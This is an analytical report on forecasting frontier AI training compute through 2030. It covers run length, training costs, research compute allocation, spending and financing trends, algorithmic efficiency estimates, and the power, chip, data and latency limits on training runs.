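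The value of a run changes gradually near the limit. By the same formula, six-month and twelve-month runs both achieve 94% of the maximum value. Extending a run from 100 days to six months adds about a third to its value, but extending it from six months to 8.6 adds only another 6%. A company worried about its competitors would have little reason to wait for that last gain, so runs may stop lengthening well before nine months. The EPRI paper similarly projects that run length will grow by 10–20% a year, and the middle of that range leads to runs of about 200 days in 2030.

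The argument assumes that a developer cannot improve a run after starting it, which is only partly true. Epoch thinks developers can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort, so it leaves growing training budgets out of its main calculation. It still counts progress in hardware, because a company that buys chips today gives up the chance to buy better ones later. If developers could also adopt new methods partway through, longer runs would remain worthwhile.

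Data on single sites give another estimate of how much growth in training compute would slow once runs stop lengthening. The largest site's computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year, so the compute of a run that fills it would grow at the same rate if run length stayed fixed, compared with 4.6× a year if runs kept lengthening by 1.4× a year. To sustain 4.6× growth without longer runs, developers would have to build large sites faster than they have since 2024, use a larger share of each site for training, or link several sites together.

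## Spending and how developers divide their compute

According to Epoch AI's trends page, the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5× a year. That fits the other trends. If training compute grows 5× a year and each dollar buys 1.4 to 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, costs should grow 3.3× to 3.6× a year.

### What a cost estimate includes

The simplest estimates assume that the developer rents its chips:

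cost = number of chips × hours of training × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI used this method for GPT-4.5 because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP. It assumed 40,000–100,000 H100s, 90–165 days of training and $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. The run would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at their low ends and $1.2 billion if all three were at their high ends.

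The rental price covers electricity, the building, the wear on the chips and the cloud company's profit. An estimate for a developer that owns its chips has to add up these costs separately. In *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2025) puts the full price of a system with 100,000 H100s at $4–5 billion. If the system lasts four years, a run of 100 days uses up about 7% of its value, or $310 million. Electricity for 150 MW over the same period adds about $25 million at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour would cost $480 million.

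The system therefore costs about 15 times as much as one 100-day run on it, so cost figures differ greatly depending on which of the two they cover. Neither figure includes salaries. Staff costs are hard to assign to a single run because researchers work on several projects at once, and outsiders often can't see what a company spends on staff. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the company's other expenses.

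### Why final runs are a minority of research compute

Before its final training run, a developer tests ideas at small and medium scale, generates training data, and trains models it never releases. At the frontier, nobody else has shown which ideas work at the next scale, so a developer has to pay for many experiments that fail.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final training runs with total spending on research compute at three companies.

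| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. OpenAI has not published a figure, so Epoch AI estimated its total from investor documents that journalists saw. These listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, which brought the total to $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%. The documents date from September 2024, so the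 figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections.

To estimate the cost of final runs, Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute into chip-hours and multiplied these by a rental price. They counted models released about a quarter after the spending, because developers pay for a model's compute some months before its release. They drew utilization, prices and any unknown FLOP figures at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times. For reinforcement learning, the main text gives a utilization range of 5–20%, but the appendix gives 1–10%. The appendix's range would make the same reinforcement learning about three times as expensive.

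MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed total leaves out hardware the company owns.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works. MiniMax may fit this pattern. Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but the share of research compute it spent on final runs was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether followers need fewer experiments, but all three spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

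The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Final runs make up a larger share of the FLOP because experiments leave chips idle between jobs and during debugging. If final runs took 10% of spending and ran at 40% utilization, while everything else ran at 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the operations.

### Larger runs without more chips

The size of a developer's largest run also depends on how many of its chips it commits to that run. At the end of 2025, a tenth of OpenAI's chips could have performed about 6e26 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than Grok 4's training took. Half of them could have performed about 3e27. This fivefold increase is as much as the frontier trend adds in a year, and OpenAI could have achieved it without buying more chips. However, a company can make this gain only once, and it has to give up experiments or turn away customers during the run.

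Developers have less room to enlarge their final training runs by reallocating compute than those runs' low share of yearly spending suggests. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 100,000 to nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a GPT-4.5 cluster of about 60,000 H100s would have occupied perhaps a third of the company's chips while it was running. The run still cost less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on compute that year because it lasted only a few months. OpenAI could have made the run about three times as large by committing all its chips during those months, but not ten times as large.

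Spending on research compute can grow faster or slower than total compute spending. OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.4-fold, from about $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025, but research's share fell from nearly three quarters to about half, so research spending grew only 1.6-fold. Anthropic's compute spending grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $8.95 billion, while the part for training, research and internal use grew 4.9-fold, to at least $5.93 billion. The Anthropic figures are estimates from the company's filing for its initial public offering (IPO), reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). They include Anthropic's everyday use of Claude and do not separate out final training runs.

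Anyone who projects training FLOP from a company's chips must therefore also assume how the company divides its compute. Holding that split constant is a reasonable default, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures show that it can shift considerably within a year.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Developers can also grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking over capacity that others use today. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI examined how long this could last. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 4× a year, while the world's stock of AI compute had tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation.

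If the two companies start with 20% and keep growing 4× a year while the stock grows 3×, their share after t years is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. It would pass 100% within another year, so their growth would have to slow to the growth rate of total production before then.

You calls this a naive illustration, and the date depends heavily on both growth rates. The world's capacity grew only 2.6× in the year to November 2026. If that rate held and the two companies still grew 4× a year, they would reach 80% in a little over three years. If they slowed to 3×, it would take nearly ten. Other developers want the same chips. Epoch's September 2026 estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that You thought were probably running at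 the end of 2025. If all five grew 4× a year against 3× for the world, they would be using all of the world's capacity in just over three years.

Much of the remaining capacity runs recommendation systems, such as the one that orders posts on Instagram, or serves smaller AI companies and users of open-weight models. The five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent out much of it. Owners will rent out capacity for a high enough price. SpaceXAI agreed to rent its direct competitor Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

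Newer figures show that both companies are still expanding quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, November 2026) puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and OpenAI's growth at 3× a year. Anthropic's own accounts show that its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were 329% higher than a year earlier, or 4.3× as large, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

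These rates measure spending, while the 4× in You's illustration measures computing power. Normally a dollar buys more compute each year, so fourfold spending would buy five or six times as much. But chips have been scarce in 2026. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) reports that short-term rental prices rose more than 40% from their low in February. Google reportedly pays SpaceXAI about twice the short-term price for 110,000 Blackwell chips. If Anthropic paid 40% more for each unit of compute than a year earlier, fourfold spending would buy less than three times as much. Long-term contracts protect Anthropic from part of this increase, so its actual growth in capacity is probably between these two estimates.

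### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's argument starts from the price of the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s in 2022. The largest systems in 2024 had about 100,000 H100s, and he expected OpenAI's Abilene site to have 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Computing power therefore grows about 3.55× a year. Performance per dollar grows only about 1.4× a year, so the rest has to come from higher spending.

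| Year | Cost of the largest training system |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov considers $140 billion "borderline plausible" and thinks $770 billion is probably impossible unless AI is far more capable by then. A 2028 system could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP and would be 2,000 times as powerful as a 2022 system. Once spending stops growing, systems improve only as fast as performance per dollar, at 1.4× a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

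He adds that developers will run short of text. Sparse mixture-of-experts models need more training tokens per active parameter than dense models do, and he estimates that training one optimally with 5e28 FLOP would take 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets disclosed when he wrote had 36–40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but this run would need 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times. They could use the compute for reinforcement learning instead. In 2025 he saw no public evidence that it scaled far, but developers have since expanded it and there is now some evidence.

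Commenters on the essay mostly accepted a slowdown but disagreed about its size. One expected that, even without growing investment, chip production would grow about 1.3× a year and chip efficiency 1.2×, for a combined 1.56×. Nesov reached nearly the same rate by considering how much companies can invest. After inflation, the largest technology companies of 2025 could afford three to four times as much investment as the largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000. If that happens again, spending on the largest systems will grow slowly, and the second 2,000-fold increase will arrive around 2045. However, Nesov imagined a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery from a lower base.

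Nvidia's profit margins also came up. If competition eliminated them, a training system might cost up to 60% less, equal to a little under three years of progress at 1.4× a year. But this gain would come only once, and if it came before 2030, the later slowdown would be sharper. Another commenter pointed out that chip companies pay for research out of sales, so performance per dollar might improve more slowly once sales level off, in which case Nesov's estimate would be too optimistic.

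The best argument against Nesov's slowdown is the growth in AI revenue since he wrote, because he expects the slowdown only if AI does not become a transformative commercial success. He assumed that a company with a mildly useful product for everyone in the world would earn about $100 billion a year, which he thought could support a $200 billion project every two years. According to Epoch AI (2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

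Developers can also spread the cost of a system over several years. Over five years, a $140 billion system costs $28 billion a year before interest and electricity, or about 40% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The 2030 system would cost $154 billion a year, more than the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August. Revenue growth has made the 2028 system look affordable, but paying for the 2030 system still depends on several more years of rapid growth.

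Construction may fall behind Nesov's trend even if developers have the money. His 2028 system equals about 15 million H100s, four times the capacity Epoch projects for the largest site in January 2028. In the comments, he thought a 2 GW site was more likely for 2028 than the 5 GW his trend required.

### How long the money can last

Companies now spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, which You puts at almost 1% of gross world product. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft alone had capital expenditure of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Analysts expect them to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

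Suppose total spending on AI is $1 trillion in 2027 and each dollar continues to buy 1.49 times as much compute every year, as it has recently.

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in new computing capacity per year | Spending in 2030 | Share of today's world product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5× | $1 trillion | just under 1% |
| 1.7× | 2.5× | $5 trillion | just under 5% |
| 2.7× | 4× | $20 trillion | just under 20% |

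The bottom row shows what leading developers would need to keep growing 4× a year once they had no more chips to take over from other companies. You concludes that this could happen only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Even in the middle row, which continues the largest cloud companies' recent spending growth, AI would soon become one of the largest investments in history relative to the economy.

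The cost of individual runs leads to a similar conclusion. GPT-4.5 cost $390 million to train in 2024. If costs grow 3.5× a year from there, a run would cost about $60 billion in 2028 and $700 billion in 2030. Part of the past increase came from longer runs, which occupy the chips for more days. If run length stays fixed, costs would grow about 2.5× a year and reach roughly $95 billion in 2030. A very large company might be able to pay that, but $700 billion for a single model is hard to imagine with revenues near their present level.

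Lenders have been willing to finance the next few years of compute in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of that amount. Investors provided the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

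That conclusion is convincing for 2027 but weaker for later years, because the borrowing depends partly on guarantees from Broadcom and Google. In 2026 Google's capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its operations for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Amazon, Meta and Oracle are in the same position, and OpenAI's latest funding round raised $11 billion of the $30 billion it had hoped for, according to Understanding AI.

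Contracts also secure less growth than their total size suggests. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, but only $70 billion of that is due in the next 12 months. This $70 billion is 1.8 times its current yearly spending rate, so another fourfold increase would require large additional purchases.

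Whether the companies keep increasing their compute spending will depend on their revenue. Anthropic's sales rose about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the second quarter's growth rate, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Four quarters of 45% growth would still increase sales more than fourfold in a year. Data from the payments company Ramp are less encouraging. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that Ramp's business customers increased their spending on AI models by only 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. One month of data from one company's customers is weak evidence, but growth of 2% a month comes to less than 1.3× a year. If revenue grew that slowly, investors would be unlikely to finance several more years of 3× or 4× growth in compute spending.

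## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Chips, power and money determine how many operations a developer can perform. What those operations achieve also depends on training methods and data, which improve from year to year. Forecasters express this improvement as algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that reaches the same benchmark score with half the training compute is twice as efficient. Effective compute combines both kinds of growth:

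effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If a developer's training compute grows 4× a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, its effective compute grows 12× a year.

| Years after the base year | Training compute | Efficiency gain | Effective compute | Compute needed to match the first model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1e26 | 1× | 1e26 | 1e26 |
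| 1 | 4e26 | 3× | 1.2e27 | 3.3e25 |
| 2 | 1.6e27 | 9× | 1.4e28 | 1.1e25 |
| 4 | 2.6e28 | 81× | 2.1e30 | 1.2e24 |

After four years, the developer's model should perform as well as one trained with 2.1e30 FLOP using the base year's methods. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody will train a model that large with outdated methods. The last column is easier to check, since developers do train small models that match older large ones.

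A forecast of effective compute depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grew 6× a year instead of 3×, effective compute would be 16 times as large after four years. Over the same period, 6× annual growth in training compute instead of 4× would make it about five times as large.

### How researchers measure the rate

Much later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers or evaluators had measured their loss on standard texts, and fitted an extended scaling law:

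L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are constants. N and D are the *effective* numbers of parameters and training tokens, which equal the actual numbers multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, multiplying the two factors' annual growth multiples gives the annual growth in efficiency. In the preferred fit, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or grew about 2.7× a year (1.8–6.3×), which forecasters usually round to 3×.

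The estimate covers only pretraining and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay by the study's first author, calls this assumption "clearly false" and acknowledges that it could have biased the rate substantially. Developers also increased compute while they improved their methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

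Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead of loss. Single benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to training compute:

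capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k describes how much extra compute helps, and b describes the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, because Meta trained each family with a single recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency is

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6×

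This result is based on just twelve Llama models. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4× a year, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. A low k makes compute look less useful, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to better methods.

On the same scale, frontier capability rose about 0.55 units a year, so better methods and data would account for roughly half of the progress. The 2024 study attributed 5–40% of the improvement to them.

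### Catching up with an earlier frontier

Matching an old capability is easier than reaching a new one. Once a strong model exists, other developers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train smaller models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of BERT's training compute. But DistilBERT could be trained this way only because BERT already existed, and distilling BERT doesn't produce a model better than BERT.

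The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, it identifies the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median fall is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. After also considering other studies, MIRI settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

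The individual lines range from 2× to 30,000× a year. MIRI's full post explains the steepest line, which starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less compute. The line is so steep because xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got, not because training became ten times as efficient in that week.

A critic in the comments suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole estimate, but withdrew the claim after removing both left the median at 16× and lowered the average only to 44×. The critic still considered the method unreliable, but predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the following year. The critic expected real progress to be slower, because some of that fall would come from developers training for the benchmarks. Both sides still thought that 3× a year was too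 low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

If efficiency improves 20× a year, a capability that first took 5e26 FLOP would take 2.5e25 a year later. At 3× a year, it would take 1.7e26. The faster rate is relevant to how soon smaller developers can match today's leading models. It is too high for forecasting the leading developers' own effective compute, because the leaders have no better model to learn from.

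### Where the gains come from

Extending the 2024 rate over about a decade implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues cautioned that they had not observed a gain of that size in their data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct that gain from individual inventions.

Researchers trained small models and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most changes, such as better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), saved less than a factor of two. The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current ones. The advantage of transformers grows with scale. They needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher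 one.

Developers also gained effective compute by changing how they divided training compute between parameters and text. Until 2022, the standard advice was to spend most additional compute on more parameters rather than more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Following the old advice wasted little compute on small models but more as models grew.

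Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3e22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. But the largest model in their experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The 2024 study, using a different method, estimated the transformer's gain at only about 7×.

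Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, which may matter more than changes to the models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained each combination with up to 1e19 FLOP. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the gain from data was due to more careful filtering of web pages. Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps large models less, because large models have room to learn from text of mixed quality.

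| Estimate | What it compares | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark scores of frontier models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute for a score already reached, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Individual inventions, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | not stated |
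| Patel and Han | Small models on easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The two lowest exclude post-training, and Patel and Han also exclude synthetic (model-generated) data. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Its author led both of the Ho studies, so this is an informed judgement but not independent of them.

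### Why the two factors cannot always be multiplied

The formula for effective compute treats training compute and efficiency as independent. If some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from compute growth.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that use ever more compute but no new methods. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but does not grow relative to an ordinary transformer. Someone who uses the LSTM baseline could therefore keep measuring progress after researchers had stopped developing new methods.

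This matters most if compute growth slows. The 63% goes with compute growth of 4.1× a year, which means that efficiency rises roughly with the 0.35th power of compute. Suppose efficiency grows 3× a year in total, made up of this 1.63× and another 1.84× that does not depend on scale. If compute growth then falls to 1.5× a year, simple multiplication predicts that effective compute will grow 1.5 × 3 = 4.5× a year. But the scale-dependent part would slow to 1.5^0.35 ≈ 1.15×, so the actual growth would be

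1.5 × 1.84 × 1.15 ≈ 3.2× a year

Separate efficiency gains also overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies published improvements together is likely to overestimate the total. The savings Gundlach and colleagues measured for individual changes multiply to 21.7×, but all the changes together saved only 7.9×. Patel and Han's gains from data and model design multiply to 44×, but the joint gain of 1.57× a year comes to about 15× over six years. In both cases, the combined gain was about a third of the product.

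Developers also need compute to find better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and some good ideas show little benefit until someone tries them at scale. Slower growth in compute could therefore slow the discovery of new methods, unless more research labour can make up for it.

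Some efficiency estimates count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of a company whose utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but a forecast based on constant utilization already includes it in the growth of compute.

Falling costs can also lead to double counting. The essay compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that performs about as well and costs $73. Of this 600-fold reduction, the essay attributes 6× to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning methods, 2.5× to software tuned to the hardware and 8× to better data. The split is a rough guess by someone who claims no expertise in training language models. Treating the whole 600× as algorithmic efficiency and then multiplying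 it by the gain in compute per dollar would count the hardware improvement twice.

Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with general capability. Developers may train for particular tests, or test questions may end up in the training data. Epoch AI's essay treats this as grounds for only slightly less confidence in fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

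### Returns to reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning adds little capability per unit of compute. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, while in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens before getting a single grade. A pass-or-fail grade contains at most one bit of information. Ord also attributes much of the improvement in reasoning models to the longer answers they write, and so to extra inference compute.

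One reply is that developers can use inference compute to improve training. A model works on problems at length, software filters out the wrong answers, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. The next model may then solve the same problems with less reasoning. Developers would have to measure how much of the extra inference compute is still needed after several rounds.

Another reply is based on developers' choices, such as OpenAI's decision to rely on reinforcement learning for GPT-5 instead of a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning had high returns when it made up a small share of training, but much weaker evidence about its returns at a large share, which is the case that matters for 2030.

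It is also unclear how widely the results apply. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) notes that AI companies pay for training tasks that teach models specific skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He doubts that this approach makes sense if AI is close to learning the way people do. If every skill needs its own training tasks, more compute alone will not produce broad gains.

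The switch to reasoning models also complicates the efficiency estimates. If the switch brought a one-time gain of 10× spread over two years, an underlying rate of 3× a year would appear as about 9.5× a year. Extending the higher rate to 2030 would assume further breakthroughs of the same size.

### Compute at inference

Training FLOP predicts capability less well when a model's performance depends on how long it reasons. On the index that MIRI used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not, according to a comment on MIRI's full post. The model's training compute was the same in both cases.

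MIRI used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting and did not count inference compute, so some of the measured savings in training may reflect compute that moved to inference. In the post's comparison of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better than Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer. Longer reasoning doesn't account for all of the saving, though, since the two models performed about equally well after pretraining alone.

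Prices show the same shift. MIRI calculates that the price per token for a given benchmark score fell by 37–82× a year. The post cites a separate study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the total cost of running the benchmarks, including the extra tokens, fell by only 5–10× a year.

MIRI considers inference costs a minor issue for catastrophic risks, because a model may need to succeed at a dangerous task only once and a single attempt is usually cheap. Inference costs matter more for tasks that a company wants to do millions of times. A model that can do such a task only after very long reasoning may be too expensive to use widely, even if its training FLOP and benchmark scores match those of a model that answers quickly.

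## Combining the limits into a FLOP range for 2030

A training run needs power, chips, data and time, so the scarcest one sets its maximum size. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest run each constraint would allow by 2030, then identified the smallest of these. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
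| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | up to nine months of training | 3e30 to 1e32 |

A developer can train at one campus or across several, so Epoch uses the higher of the two power limits. This limit ranges from 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, with a midpoint of 2e29 on a logarithmic scale. Chips are the next tightest limit, with a median of 9e29 FLOP. Epoch's conclusion that runs of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible therefore depends mainly on power.

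The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a higher figure of about 2e30 FLOP by 2030, or 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute, but bases it on chip production alone.

### The data limit

Epoch converted data into FLOP using a rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study, 20 training tokens per parameter. A model trained on D tokens then has D ÷ 20 parameters, so

training compute = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

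Epoch estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a training run of 7.5e28 FLOP. The stock could be as small as 100 trillion tokens if developers use only existing collections of web pages, or as large as 3,000 trillion if they also get private text. Epoch assumed that developers would discard four-fifths of the web text as low quality and train on the rest five times, so these two adjustments cancel out.

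The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which add 440 trillion tokens to the stock of training data at 22 tokens per image or second. Epoch wrote that this could triple the data and allow runs ten times as large, but its central figures raise the total only from 500 to 940 trillion tokens, which allows runs 3.5 times as large. The figure of 22 tokens is a rough guess, with a range from 2 to 290.

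Data has the widest range of any constraint because compute depends on the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold uncertainty about tokens becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about FLOP. Epoch illustrated the top of the range by starting with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. If this stock doubled by 2030 and developers kept a fifth of it and trained on that part ten times, they would train on more than 20 quadrillion tokens, counting repeats.

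The conversion from tokens to FLOP is uncertain too. Mixture-of-experts models may need more text per active parameter, which could lower the ceiling by a factor of ten or more. But a developer that runs out of text can keep enlarging the model and accept a smaller gain from each additional FLOP.

Epoch's ceiling excludes synthetic data, which could remove the data limit but would take a lot of compute to generate. Suppose a model with N parameters generates the training text, reasoning at length so that each token takes ten times the usual inference compute, or 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP. A new model trained with ten times as much compute as the first would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it would take 6 × 3.2N ≈ 19N FLOP per token. Generating the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it. When Epoch made this calculation, nobody had shown that the approach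 works for pretraining a frontier model.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report for Google DeepMind, predicts that developers could exhaust public text before 2027 but will have enough data until 2030. One reason is reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly generated trillions of training tokens from only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. A shortage of text therefore seems more likely to make extra FLOP less useful than to stop developers from using them.

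### The latency limit

However many chips a developer has, some steps of training must happen one after another. The model has to finish learning from one batch of text before it starts on the next. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. Each step involves a short delay, or latency, so

minimum training time = delay per layer × layers × (training tokens ÷ tokens per batch)

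Each layer requires four consecutive matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Epoch put the minimum delay for one multiplication at 13.7 microseconds, of which 4.5 are for the calculation and 9.2 for exchanging results between chips in the same server. The eight multiplications for one layer therefore take at least about 110 microseconds.

Larger models have more layers and need more tokens. By Epoch's formulas, a model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers and train on 14 quadrillion tokens. With 60 million tokens per batch, which is the size that GPT-4 reportedly used, that makes about 230 million batches. At 120 microseconds per layer, the run would take

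0.00012 seconds × 900 × 230 million ≈ 25 million seconds

or a little over nine months. It would use 6e31 FLOP.

A cluster of that size would also have to pass results between servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the ceiling to 7e30 FLOP. Larger batches would help, but beyond a critical batch size the model learns little more from each update. Epoch raised the ceiling by about an order of magnitude by assuming that the critical size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, an assumption it called speculative.

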